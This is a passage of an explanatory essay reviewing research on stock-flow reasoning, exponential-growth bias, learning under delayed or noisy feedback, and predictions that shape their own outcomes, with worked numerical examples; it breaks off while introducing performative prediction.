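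People make the same mistaken assumption about the climate. When Cronin and colleagues were writing, humans were emitting about twice as much greenhouse gas as natural processes removed from the atmosphere, so emissions could fall a long way while the amount in the atmosphere continued to rise. In earlier experiments by Sterman and Booth Sweeney, most adults thought that the amount in the atmosphere would follow the pattern of emissions.

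People might hold on to this assumption because it sometimes works. If the net flow into a stock grows exponentially, the stock eventually grows exponentially at the same rate. Suppose a stock starts at 1 and gains 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. It grows to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32, so the stock and the flow both double each time. Someone who saw only these five steps would have no reason to doubt that the two move together. But if the next gain is 8, the flow halves while the stock rises to 40. This is what Hogarth calls a wicked environment, because the past record supports a rule that stops working when growth slows down.

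### Would experts in the subject do better?

Doctors regularly have to keep track of stocks, such as the fluid in a patient's body, which a drip adds to and urination reduces. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, gave versions of the department store problem to 180 medical students and 180 undergraduates with no medical training. Everyone saw the same graph, which represented body fluids, bone tissue, blood glucose, body temperature, weight or people in a store, depending on the version.

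Overall, about 29% of the medical students knew when the stock was highest, compared with 13% of the undergraduates. Their medical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, because they did best on the store question, which more than two-thirds of them answered correctly. Only a third were right about body fluids, and 6.5% about blood glucose.

The medical students' scores also did not correlate significantly with how long they had studied medicine. The correlations were 0.06 for the question about the highest point and 0.02 for the question about the lowest. This is weak evidence about experienced doctors, since the students had on average only a year and a half of medical education. The comparison with undergraduates is also less reliable because the medical students answered online and the undergraduates answered on paper.

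The medical stories may also have been confusing. Insulin lowers blood glucose, but an amount of insulin isn't an amount of glucose leaving the blood, so a student who knew some physiology could reasonably object to the question. But few seem to have objected, since only 9% of the medical students across all six versions said that the highest point couldn't be determined. Another 34% chose the moment when the net inflow was greatest, an answer many of the MIT students also gave.

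### Is the problem in the reasoning or the presentation?

Fischer and Degen argue in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* that these experiments underestimate people. Cronin and colleagues had ruled out trouble with graphs partly because nearly everyone could say when the most people entered. But a person can answer that by finding the highest point, without understanding much about the graph. Several of the tasks also required drawing a graph, which is harder than reading one. Even the version in sentences was a list of 24 numbers, and people given numbers tend to calculate when they should be looking at the overall pattern.

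Fischer and Degen tested 277 people aged 18 to 75, some of them students at Heidelberg and some from the general population. Some of the problems were purely verbal, with no graphs and few or no numbers. Most people solved these, about 80% according to an abstract of the study, *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*.

Pictures can also help if they make the flows easier to add up. In *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?*, researchers drew each flow as the amount that enters or leaves in one unit of time, so it looked like a small stock. People who saw these drawings did better.

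So most people understand accumulation well enough to know that a crowd grows when more people arrive than leave, and they can use this knowledge if the question makes the comparison obvious. In the department store problem, they have to realize for themselves that they need to compare arrivals with departures. Many don't, including people who have passed a calculus course.

The wrong answers in the first experiment also fit this explanation. Among the students who misjudged when the store was fullest, 44% of those with a line graph chose the moment of greatest net inflow, where the gap between the lines is easy to see. Of those with a table, only 3% chose that moment, and most said the answer couldn't be determined. The graph made this particular mistake more common, but students given a table instead weren't much more likely to answer correctly.

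How the task is presented therefore matters a great deal, but the failure can still do harm. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about deficits, emissions and investment from figures and charts, which resemble the versions of the task they find hard. Someone who gets the verbal version right may still look at a chart of falling emissions and conclude that the problem is going away.

### Growth that compounds

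Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor each period. Savings grow this way if the interest stays in the account, because each year's interest is a percentage of a larger sum. People tend to underestimate the result, as if the account gained the same amount every year.

In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a short series of numbers, such as a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years, and asked them to estimate intuitively what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who instead adds the latest increase, 93, five more times gets 613, less than 3% of the correct answer.

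When people estimated exponential growth, it was common for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and the error was worse for series that grew faster. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help. More data doesn't seem to help either, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978).

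The "correct" answer assumes that pollution will grow 150-fold in five years, but a sensible person might expect something to stop it first. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) avoided this problem by asking about investments with stated interest rates and paying people for accuracy, so the answers depended only on arithmetic. They estimated that about a third of a representative sample of Americans ignored compounding completely, so doubts about whether growth will continue can't fully explain the errors.

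People also made this error during a real epidemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans from late March 2020. In the first, 537 people tended to see the spread of the coronavirus as linear. In the other two, instructions to avoid this mistake led people to see the growth as faster. This is more encouraging than the 1975 result, though recognizing that an epidemic is growing quickly is easier than estimating its size.

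### The same arithmetic with an uncertain rate

Even someone who calculates compound growth perfectly needs to know the growth rate, and small differences in the rate become large differences in the result. For example, METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, tracks how quickly models' *time horizon* grows. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019.

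Over two years (730 days), the horizon doubles 8.2 times at the faster rate, growing by a factor of 2^8.2, or about 300. At the slower rate it doubles 3.7 times, growing by a factor of about 13. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore reach seven weeks of full-time work at the faster rate, but less than two days at the slower rate.

Neither number is a forecast, since growth could speed up or slow down, and the one-hour starting point is only for illustration. The example shows how much a projection depends on the years used to estimate the trend. An error in the starting point matters much less. METR reported in March 2026 that a correction to its method had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A starting point that is 20% too high makes the projection 20% too high, whereas the choice between the two doubling times changes it by a factor of more than 20.

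In principle, a forecaster could find out which rate was closer after six months instead of two years. By then, the horizon would have quadrupled at the faster rate and not quite doubled at the slower one. But the measurements have to stay reliable long enough to tell these apart, and METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

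## How do delay and noise impair learning, and would a better reasoner escape?

The students who misjudged the department store graph heard right away that they were wrong, so delay can't explain their difficulty. Other researchers have tested delay directly by giving people the same task with a shorter or longer wait for results.

### Fighting a simulated forest fire

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer did much of this work with a simulated forest fire. The participant plays a fire chief at a command post. A spotter plane reports where the forest is burning, the chief sends out fire-fighting units, and the units report where they are and what they are doing. Meanwhile, the fire spreads with the wind.

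In 1991, Brehmer and Allard varied how complicated this task was and how late the feedback arrived. People did worse with delayed feedback, and Hsiao and Richardson report that they also failed to adapt. They didn't spend longer on their decisions, use information differently, or delegate more to the units. Delegating more might have helped, because a unit at the fire can see it without waiting for a report. An earlier experiment of Brehmer's, however, found that people did take more time when there were delays.

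The right response to a delay depends on what causes it. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* (2005), distinguish three kinds:

- *Dead time* passes before the system starts to respond at all, as when cold water has to leave the shower pipe.
- A *time constant* is the time the response itself takes, as when a radiator slowly warms a room.
- An *information delay* passes before news of the effect arrives, as when the heating bill comes at the end of the quarter.

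All three look the same to someone who has made a decision and is still waiting for a result.

In Brehmer's experiments, people coped fairly well with time constants, which they could see on the screen as the units crossed the map. They learned to send many units quickly. Dead time and late reports gave them much more trouble, possibly because they couldn't see these delays and had to infer them.

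But people can cope with a delay without learning how long it is. In *Achieving what cannot be done* (2004), Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight 28 fires each. Fires near the base needed one unit, while distant fires needed four because they would have spread by the time the units arrived. The students sent an average of 4.2 units to the distant fires, but they also sent 3.2 to the close ones. They had moved most of their units before the fires started, perhaps so that they could treat every fire similarly. In a second experiment with 40 students, those who had to leave their units in place until a fire started did not distinguish between close and distant fires.

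Brehmer and Elg then tried giving better feedback. Their 46 students fought 60 fires, each of which needed either one unit or two. The program immediately showed them whether they had made the best decision, and if they hadn't, they had to watch the correct solution. The students didn't improve measurably over the 60 fires. They seemed to follow a "better safe than sorry" rule, sending more units than necessary.

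People can therefore manage a system with delays tolerably well without knowing how long anything takes, provided that overreacting does little harm. Forecasters can't protect themselves by erring in one direction. A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A probability that is 20 percentage points too high worsens this score by as much, on average, as one that is 20 points too low.

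### When the better strategy pays off later

In the fire-fighting task, people had one goal and had to work out how much effort it required. A manager may also have to choose between a strategy that brings results now and one that brings them later. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, studied this choice in two experiments with a simulated service firm. A conference paper, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, seems to describe an early version of one of these experiments, and gives the design and the numbers.

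Each player decided how much to pay employees and how to structure their work. Two combinations did well. Low pay with simple, standardized jobs brought in profits quickly. High pay with more complex jobs was 50% more profitable in the long run, but the firm first had to invest in a more capable workforce. A player who moved toward the better strategy would therefore see profits fall before they rose.

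Players ran the firm four times from the start, for 24 simulated quarters each time. Then they named the strategy they thought would work best in the long term. The researchers randomly assigned them to short or long delays, and to results with or without noise. Of the 859 people recruited online, a third passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 of those completed the experiment attentively.

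Players with long delays chose lower pay and simpler work, which put them closer to the less profitable strategy. In a regression, long delays lowered the performance of the chosen strategies by 3,448 points on the study's scale (standard error 1,007), an effect unlikely to be due to chance. But the regression, which also included noise and the players' backgrounds, explained only 7% of the variation in performance, so most of the differences between players had other causes.

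Noise lowered performance by about 1,600 points when delays were short, but by only about 230 when they were long. This difference was only marginally significant, so the evidence for it is weak. If it is real, players with long delays may have been learning so little from their results that adding noise did hardly any further harm.

These delays lasted several quarters of simulated time but much less real time, so the players didn't have to remember a decision from years ago. They could also restart the firm and try the other strategy. A real manager facing the same delays would have a harder time.

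Rahmandad and Gary also found that delay and uncertainty made people more likely to stick with the strategy they already believed in. Experienced managers were more confident in their beliefs than the general participants. They did worse when the firm didn't work as they expected, because the feedback was too slow and unclear to change the strong opinions their experience had given them.

### A delay of a few seconds

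Someone learning to pick ripe avocados has to learn both that softness matters more than size and how soft is soft enough. *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?* (Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby, 2026) tested whether delayed feedback affects these two kinds of learning differently.

Participants in the first experiment sorted striped discs into two categories. The researchers told them which feature to use, for example that thick stripes meant category A and thin stripes meant B, so they only had to learn the cut-off between thick and thin. Once they got nine out of ten right, they moved on to a new problem with a different cut-off. One group got feedback half a second after answering, and another got it after 3.5 seconds. A third group also got quick feedback but waited 3.5 seconds before the next disc appeared.

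People with delayed feedback needed more trials to learn each cut-off than either of the other groups, by just over one standard deviation, which is a large difference. The third group had equally slow sessions but learned about as quickly as the first, so the slower pace can't explain the result, and the wait between answer and feedback seems to be the cause.

One possible explanation is that feedback strengthens or weakens whichever connections in the brain were recently active, and that the trace of this activity fades within seconds. Another is that people remember a cut-off and adjust it after each mistake. Crossley and colleagues found that cut-off models could reproduce the results only if adjustments got smaller as the delay got longer. In their version, an adjustment after a 3.5-second delay is one-seventh the size of one after half a second.

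However, the difference between the groups appeared only when the researchers excluded people who had learned unusually slowly, which left 42 of the 59 participants. Their reason was that these slow learners looked statistically like a separate group and may not have been paying attention. But it is risky to exclude slow learners from an experiment that measures how quickly people learn.

In the second experiment, 34 students had to discover which of six features, such as color, shape or size, mattered. Each feature had only two values, so there was no cut-off to learn. The 17 students with delayed feedback seem to have done somewhat worse than the 17 with a long pause between trials, but not significantly so (*p* = 0.06 for the number of problems solved). With groups this small, an experiment would miss an effect of half a standard deviation about 70% of the time. Better support for the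 claim comes from earlier studies, in which delays of up to ten seconds didn't significantly slow this kind of learning.

We can't learn much about long delays from these experiments, because someone who checks a ten-year-old forecast reads it in a written record and doesn't rely on brain activity that fades within seconds. The experiments do suggest that delay may harm one part of a skill but not another.

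### Looking for a rule that always works

Brehmer also wrote "In one word: Not from experience" (1980), one of the best-known arguments about noise. He argued that people often fail to learn from noisy experience because they look for a rule that works every time, when the true rule works only on average.

He drew on experiments in which people learn to predict something from a cue. For example, in each of many trials, a participant sees a line, guesses a number, and then sees the correct number. The experimenter calculates each number from the line's length by a fixed rule and adds a random error. The participant should find the rule and keep using it, accepting that most guesses will be somewhat off.

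Instead, people try one rule after another. They usually start by assuming that a longer line means a higher number. When this seems to fail, they try other patterns, such as a curve or a rule that a longer line means a lower number. Because they expect the right rule to be exact, they may find it and then drop it after a few misses caused by chance. When no exact rule works, they tend to conclude that there is no rule at all.

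Researchers who run these experiments can separate a person's ignorance of the rule from unsteadiness in applying it. In its simplest form, their formula is:

accuracy = knowledge × consistency × predictability

Each term is a correlation. *Accuracy* is how closely a person's guesses match the outcomes. *Knowledge* is how closely the person's rule matches the best rule, and *consistency* is how closely the person's guesses follow their own rule. *Predictability* is how closely the best rule matches the outcomes, and the person can't change it.

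Suppose the predictability is 0.6. Someone who has learned the best rule and always follows it has an accuracy of 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. If they keep second-guessing the rule, they add noise of their own. With a consistency of 0.6, their accuracy falls to 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. People in these experiments tend to become less consistent as the task becomes less predictable.

Brehmer's title overstates the case, because people can learn simple rules from noisy examples. They find it harder to realize that a rule with exceptions may still be the best one available. A person's failure to find a rule is therefore poor evidence that an environment has zero validity in Kahneman and Klein's sense.

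There is less evidence about noise in dynamic tasks. In their review, Hsiao and Richardson describe a 1980 experiment by Mackinnon and Wearing in which people ran a simulated welfare administration. Random variation seemed to make them perform worse, but none of the other studies in the review repeated the finding.

### Four simulated learners

*Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2002) simulated four learners, some much more sophisticated than others, to test whether people learn badly from delayed results because they are impatient, stubborn or inconsistent. If so, a computer without these weaknesses should do much better.

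Each learner divides 100 units of a resource among three activities. It might be a plant manager who divides workers' time among process improvement, production and maintenance. If the amounts are *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃, the payoff is:

payoff = *A*₁^(1/2) × *A*₂^(1/3) × *A*₃^(1/6)

The best division is 50, 33.3 and 16.7, which gives a payoff of about 36.4. The researchers made this problem easy on purpose. The formula never changes, the results contain no noise, and the payoff has only one peak, so a learner that keeps making changes that raise the payoff will reach the best division.

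The learners start from a random division and have 240 periods to improve it, which would be 20 years if each period were a month. They try random variations on what they are doing, and experiment less when recent variations haven't helped. They use the results in different ways:

- The reinforcement learner puts more into whatever it was doing when the payoff was high, and gradually forgets older results.
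- The myopic searcher tries nearby divisions and moves toward one that beats its recent average.
- The correlation learner checks whether the payoff has recently risen or fallen with each activity, then does more or less of that activity.
- The regression learner knows the form of the payoff formula and has to find only the exponents. Every few periods, it estimates them from all its past results and calculates the best division.

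Without delays, all four learners averaged between 94% and 99.8% of the best possible payoff. The researchers then delayed the effect of the first activity by up to 16 periods, but the learners still assumed that everything took effect immediately. As the delay got longer, every learner's average payoff, even the regression learner's, eventually fell below 74.5%, the average for choosing a division at random and never changing it. Dividing the resource equally would have earned 92%.

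A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the plant manager starts with 30 units on improvement, 50 on production and 20 on maintenance. Improvement takes four periods to have any effect, but the manager doesn't know this. In period 1, the manager moves ten units from production to improvement, then moves them back in period 3:

| Period | Division chosen | Division affecting the payoff | Payoff |
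|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30, 50, 20 | 30, 50, 20 | 33.2 |
| 1–2 | 40, 40, 20 | 30, 40, 20 | 30.9 |
| 3–4 | 30, 50, 20 | 30, 50, 20 | 33.2 |
| 5–6 | 30, 50, 20 | 40, 50, 20 | 38.4 |
| 7 onward | 30, 50, 20 | 30, 50, 20 | 33.2 |

The change was good. If the manager had kept it, the payoff would have risen to 35.6 in period 5 and stayed there. But the manager saw the payoff fall right away, because production had lost ten units and the extra improvement work hadn't had time to help. The benefit arrived in periods 5 and 6, after production was back to normal, so the manager would naturally credit the old division with the best results so far.

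Learners that make this mistake often settle on a poor division and stop searching. Once every small change seems to make things worse, they have no reason to think they could do much better.

Rahmandad and colleagues based the simulation on a pattern that two of them, Repenning and Sterman, had seen at a manufacturing company. When managers pushed workers to produce more, output rose quickly because the workers spent less time on maintenance and improvement, and the damage from this appeared later. The managers concluded that pressure worked, that the workers were lazy, and that improvement programs were a waste of time.

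### A wrong belief about the delay

The regression learner does badly because it assumes the wrong delay. It matches each payoff with the current division, when part of that payoff came from an earlier one. Its errors don't come from impatience, forgetting or miscalculation, and it would have learned well if it had known the delay's true length.

The researchers also ran 3,000 simulations in which the true delay and the delay that the learners assumed varied separately between 0 and 16 periods. Payoffs are again percentages of the best possible:

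| Learner | Average payoff without delay | Average payoff with varied delays | Points lost per period of error about the delay | Runs in which it settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 99.7 | 84.5 | 2.6 | 95% |
| Correlation | 99.8 | 76.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Myopic search | 97.4 | 62.8 | 1.2 | 80% |
| Reinforcement | 93.8 | 76.6 | 0.7 | 99% |

The regression learner still did best overall, but it lost the most for each period by which it misjudged the delay. This makes sense because it relied most on its assumptions. A learner that only shifts gradually toward whatever has worked before is hurt less by a mistaken theory of why it worked.

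Once the researchers accounted for errors about the delay, a longer true delay didn't lower the regression learner's payoff, but it lowered the correlation learner's by 1.65 points per period. The correlation learner uses its recent results to decide which way to move. When those results are three periods old, they show which way it should have moved three periods ago, from a position it has since left.

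This second problem seems less serious than misjudging the delay. According to the abstract of a later article, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009), all four learners reliably find the best division when they judge the delay correctly.

The simulation's biggest limitation is that its learners can never revise their belief about the delay. Rahmandad and colleagues admit that a truly rational learner would test this belief and might find the error, but they doubt this would be easy, for three reasons. Measuring a delay takes a lot of data, and researchers took decades to agree on the length of the delay in capital investment. Experiments suggest that people neglect delays even when they know about them. And a learner that has settled on a poor division sees no sign that its assumptions are wrong.

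The first two are good reasons to worry about people, but they don't establish what a better reasoner could do. This simulation looks easy to solve. Because the payoff has no noise, a regression using the right delay would fit the past results perfectly, and one using a wrong delay generally wouldn't. The learner could run 17 regressions, one for each whole number of periods from 0 to 16, and keep the one that fit. If all three activities could have different delays, it would need to try 17³ = 4,913 combinations, which is still easy for a computer. The search would be slower and less certain if the payoff were noisy or the learner had stopped varying what it did.

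Learning from delayed feedback would be much harder for a learner that didn't know what kind of delay to look for. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organizations that had to learn how their earlier actions affected their present performance. He found that the complexity of this problem grows exponentially with the length of the delay. For example, an organization that chooses among three actions each month has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of actions over five months, and 59,049 over ten. The simulated organizations often gave up on good long-term strategies too early, because the first steps seemed worthless on their own.

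A better reasoner could escape the trap in the simulated factory, but only by questioning its assumptions. This is the full learning loop from Sterman's 1994 paper, in which people revise their mental models as well as their decisions.

### What delay costs a learner that makes no mistakes about it

Even a learner that knows which decision led to which result has to wait for the results. In "Online Learning under Delayed Feedback" (2013), a machine learning theory paper, Joulani, György and Szepesvári derived limits on how much this waiting worsens a learner's performance.

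In their setting, a learner makes a decision in each of *n* rounds and learns the result *τ* rounds later, though they also allow the delay to vary. They measure its performance by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does in total than if it had made the best single choice in every round. Regret always grows at first because the learner doesn't know the best choice, but a good learner's regret grows more and more slowly. *R*(*n*) is an upper limit on the learner's regret after *n* rounds when there is no delay.

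The cost of delay depends on how the world behaves. In a *stochastic* problem, the results contain noise, but the odds behind them stay the same. In an *adversarial* problem, the results can change in any way at all, as if an opponent were choosing them. With a fixed delay, the limits on regret are:

stochastic: *R*(*n*) + *C* × *τ*

adversarial: (*τ* + 1) × *R*(*n*/(*τ* + 1))

*C* depends on how much worse the other choices are than the best one, not on the number of rounds, so delay adds a fixed loss in a stochastic problem. The learner has to make its early decisions without any results, but after that, results arrive as often as they would have without the delay. Someone who mails a letter every day and waits a month for each reply still gets a reply every day, starting in the second month.

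The adversarial formula comes from a method in which a learner facing a delay of 99 rounds acts like a team of 100 people taking turns. The first person decides in rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on, and always has the result of their last decision before their next turn. Each person therefore faces an ordinary problem without delay, but has only a hundredth as many rounds to learn from, and the learner's total regret is the sum of the 100 people's regrets.

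Suppose that regret without delay is √*n*, the delay is 99 rounds, and *C* is 1:

| Rounds | No delay | Stochastic, with delay | Adversarial, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 199 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 10,000 |

As the number of rounds grows, the regret that delay adds in the stochastic problem becomes small compared with the regret the learner would have had anyway. In the adversarial problem, a delay of 100 rounds multiplies regret by √100 = 10, however long the learner continues. An opponent can exploit the delay by keeping conditions the same for 100 rounds and then changing them just as the learner finds out what they were.

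Real situations usually fall between these two cases. A technology may change enough in ten years that the results of old forecasts are no longer a good guide for new ones, even though the change isn't designed to fool forecasters.

These limits also depend on the learner knowing which decision produced each result. The regression learner in the factory got this wrong. A written forecast makes the matching easier because it states what it is about and when it comes due. But the result still has to arrive while the forecaster has time to use it. Someone who makes only thirty-year forecasts during a thirty-year career will retire before learning how any but the earliest turned out.

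## What happens when the learner's own actions change the outcome?

A learner can know which decision led to which result and still learn the wrong lesson, because acting on a judgment can change the result. In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth gave the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who can't give everyone good service, so he gives it to the diners he expects to tip well. Those diners do tip well, and he concludes that he can spot a generous person. But people usually tip more for good service, so he might have seen the same result if he had picked the diners at random.

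### The waiter's record

Suppose the waiter serves 100 diners in a week and has time to serve 50 of them well. Suppose also that his judgment is worthless. Whoever the diners are, 70% tip well after good service and 30% after poor service:

| | Good service | Poor service |
|---|---|---|
| Diners he expects to tip well | 35 of 50 tip well | never happens (15 of 50 would tip well) |
| Diners he expects to tip badly | never happens (35 of 50 would tip well) | 15 of 50 tip well |

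The waiter expected 50 diners to tip well and 50 to tip badly. In each group, 35 did as he expected, so he was right 70 times out of 100. If he had given everyone the same service, he would have been right 50 times, no better than chance.

His success rate really is 70%. His mistake is about where the success comes from. In this simple case, the difference he sees between the two groups has two parts:

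difference he sees = difference due to the diners + difference due to the service

In this example, the difference in tipping is 40 percentage points. The diners' own generosity accounts for none of it and the waiter's service for all 40, but he can see only the total from his tips. His record could look respectable even if his judgment were backward. If the diners he dismisses were 20 points more likely to tip well at either level of service, his favorites might tip well 60% of the time after good service, and the others 40% of the time after poor service. He would still see a 20-point difference that seemed to support his judgment.

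To find out, he would have to fill in the empty cells by serving some of his favorites badly and some of the others well. If he swapped ten diners from each group in the first example, he could expect to lose four good tips and gain four, so the test would cost him nothing. That is because his judgment is worthless, but he doesn't know that. He thinks he would be giving bad service to ten generous tippers and good service to ten poor ones.

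Acting on a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true. The waiter's service helps his predictions come true, so he becomes too confident. The father who hires a tutor because he expects his daughter to fail helps her pass, and may then stop trusting a judgment that was sound.

### Does stronger action feedback make a task harder?

*A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) varied how strongly people's actions fed back on them and how long the feedback took. Players managed a simulated inventory for 30 rounds. In each round they decided how much to change production, and they were penalized for letting the stock stray from its target and for changing production abruptly.

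Sales varied partly at random and partly with the player's production. With a link of +0.6, producing ten extra units per round raised sales by six, so the stock eventually grew by only four units per round. With a link of −0.6, the same increase reduced sales by six, so the stock eventually grew by 16 units per round. Production affected sales immediately, after two rounds, or after four rounds.

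Diehl scored each game by dividing the cost under the best possible rule by the player's cost, so a perfect player would score 1. These are the averages across the three delays:

| Strength of the link | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Players did worse as the link grew stronger in either direction, although the effect of positive links was only marginally significant. Each player was scored against the best rule for that game, so the scores already account for some games being harder. In four of the 117 games, players' costs were more than 100 times the lowest possible.

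Unlike the waiter, these players knew about the link, because Diehl told them its strength and delay before every game. They still don't seem to have adjusted their decisions enough. A later experiment, *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), had a similar result. Its participants explained their decisions as they made them, and their explanations showed that they had noticed what made the task complex but couldn't cope with it.

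Diehl found no effect of delay, but this is weak evidence, because only nine of the thirteen students who started the experiment finished it. The effect of strength also rests on those nine students, so the figures are better as an illustration than as a measurement. Rahmandad and colleagues list a later paper on the same question, Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), among the studies in which delays made people's decisions worse.

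### Overwork as proof of idleness

Nobody tells real managers how strongly their own actions affect what they see. For *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) interviewed 56 people about two improvement programs in a division of an American carmaker. One program cut the average manufacturing time from about fifteen days to less than one. The other tried to speed up product development and mostly failed. The four simulated learners are based on a pattern from this study, in which managers pressed workers for more output and decided that the workers had been lazy.

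An example shows why this conclusion is so convincing. Suppose a worker spends 34 hours a week making parts, at ten an hour, and six hours maintaining her machines. Her boss thinks she is slacking and demands more. She drops the maintenance and makes parts for all 40 hours, which raises her weekly output from 340 parts to 400. The boss takes the 18% increase as a measure of how much she was slacking, though she had no idle hours.

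If the neglected machines slow down by 2% a month, her output will stay above 340 for eight months. When it drops below 340, the boss will have eight months of evidence that pressure works, and the obvious explanation will be that she is slacking again.

Unlike the waiter, who can see how he treats each diner, the boss doesn't see everything his pressure changes, and the workers may help to hide it. Repenning and Sterman point out that workers don't like admitting they can't meet all their targets, so they quietly take shortcuts. One project manager recalled that when his part of a project fell behind, his boss made him phone in a report every hour until it was fixed. The team soon solved the problem, so the calls seemed to have worked. But the team was already working around the clock, and the calls took time away from the repair.

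The first cuts to maintenance may do no visible harm, because a factory's stock of faults grows only when new faults appear faster than workers fix them. Suppose ten new faults appear each month and the workers fix 16, so the number of faults falls by six. If the manager cuts maintenance until they fix only 12, the number still falls by two a month, which looks like proof that the factory was doing too much maintenance. Faults start to pile up only when the workers fix fewer than ten a month, and by then the manager has learned from the earlier cuts that cutting is safe.

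Conversely, managers have less incentive to invest in maintenance because they can't point to the breakdowns it prevented. One manager in the study complained that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened."

Repenning and Sterman support this account with interviews and a causal diagram, but they did not measure how managers' beliefs changed. Both programs had ended before the interviews began, so people were explaining outcomes they already knew. The factory managers also said little about what they had thought of their workers beforehand. The clearest examples of blame come from product development, where the manager in charge said that engineers in "most Western cultures" resist discipline, while the engineers said that they had too much work. Either could have been partly right, and because development projects take years, the company had few results that could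 settle the question.

One executive in the study ran something like the test the waiter never ran. When he took over a plant, the previous manager blamed its poor performance largely on one employee. The executive watched for two or three months, then gave the employee as much responsibility as he would take, and the employee became one of the best people in the plant. This is a single success story, reported by the executive himself. But he had changed how the company treated the employee, which someone acting on the old judgment would never have done.

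### When predictions set the price

A forecast can change the outcome if other people act on it. Economists have studied this in markets where participants only make predictions. For *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues put 78 people in Amsterdam into 13 artificial markets of six people each. Participants predicted the price and earned money for accuracy. A formula then turned the average of the six predictions into the actual price.

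Some of the markets worked like a market for crops, where farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the large harvest brings the price down. Others worked like a market for shares, where people who expect a high price buy, which pushes the price up. Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of "Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback"*, gives the two formulas:

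negative feedback (crops): *p* = (20/21) × (123 − *m*) + *ε*

positive feedback (shares): *p* = (20/21) × (3 + *m*) + *ε*

Here *p* is the price, *m* is the average prediction, and *ε* is a random disturbance. In both markets, if everyone predicts 60, the price is 60 apart from the disturbance. Any other shared prediction is wrong, but how wrong depends on the market:

| Average prediction | Price in the crop market | Error | Price in the share market | Error |
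|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 80 | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 81 | 40 | 41 | 80 | 1 |

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) report that prices in the crop markets quickly settled at the equilibrium, where predictions and prices agree. In the share markets, prices could swing widely or stay away from the equilibrium for a long time.

The errors suggest why. People who predict 39 in the crop market see a price of 80 and will almost certainly notice that something is wrong. In the share market they see a price of 40, which gives them little reason to doubt their prediction. If the share price has just risen from 50 to 54 and everyone expects it to rise by four again, they will all predict 58, and their predictions will push the price to about 58.1.

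Both markets are versions of one formula. Leaving out the random disturbance,

price = 60 + *b* × (average prediction − 60)

price − average prediction = (1 − *b*) × (60 − average prediction)

The number *b* measures how strongly predictions affect the price. If nobody acts on the predictions, *b* is 0, and people who predict 21 below the equilibrium see an error of 21. In the share market *b* is 20/21, so the same prediction produces an error of only 1. In the crop market *b* is −20/21, and the error grows to 41. Positive feedback therefore makes people's mistakes about the equilibrium look smaller than they are, while negative feedback makes them look larger.

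In *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, Hommes (2013) stresses the importance of situations in which expectations are wrong in theory but nearly come true. Participants in the share markets were paid for accuracy, and they could be accurate round after round without learning that the price had any tendency to return to 60. Their accuracy was therefore poor evidence that they understood the market.

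No participant had much influence alone. In a market of six, a participant who raised their prediction by six raised the average prediction by one and, under positive feedback, the price by 20/21. A participant looking for their own effect on the price would barely see it, even though the six predictions together almost entirely determined the price.

These experiments also differed from long-range forecasting in that the next price arrived soon. Evans, Hommes and colleagues found in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?* that in a standard model of asset prices, the feedback from expectations gets weaker as people forecast further ahead. If AI worked similarly, forecasts for 2045 would affect their own outcomes less than forecasts for next year would. But that result depends on how share prices work, and a company can start building a power plant today because of what it expects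 in 2045.

### A forecast that enters its own outcome

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues gave this problem a general form in 2020 and called it *performative prediction*. They were thinking of machine learning. A bank might use a model to predict which borrowers will default, for example, and charge the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The idea fits in one formula:

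expected loss of *θ* = E[ ℓ(*z*; *θ*) ], where *z* comes from *D*(*θ*)

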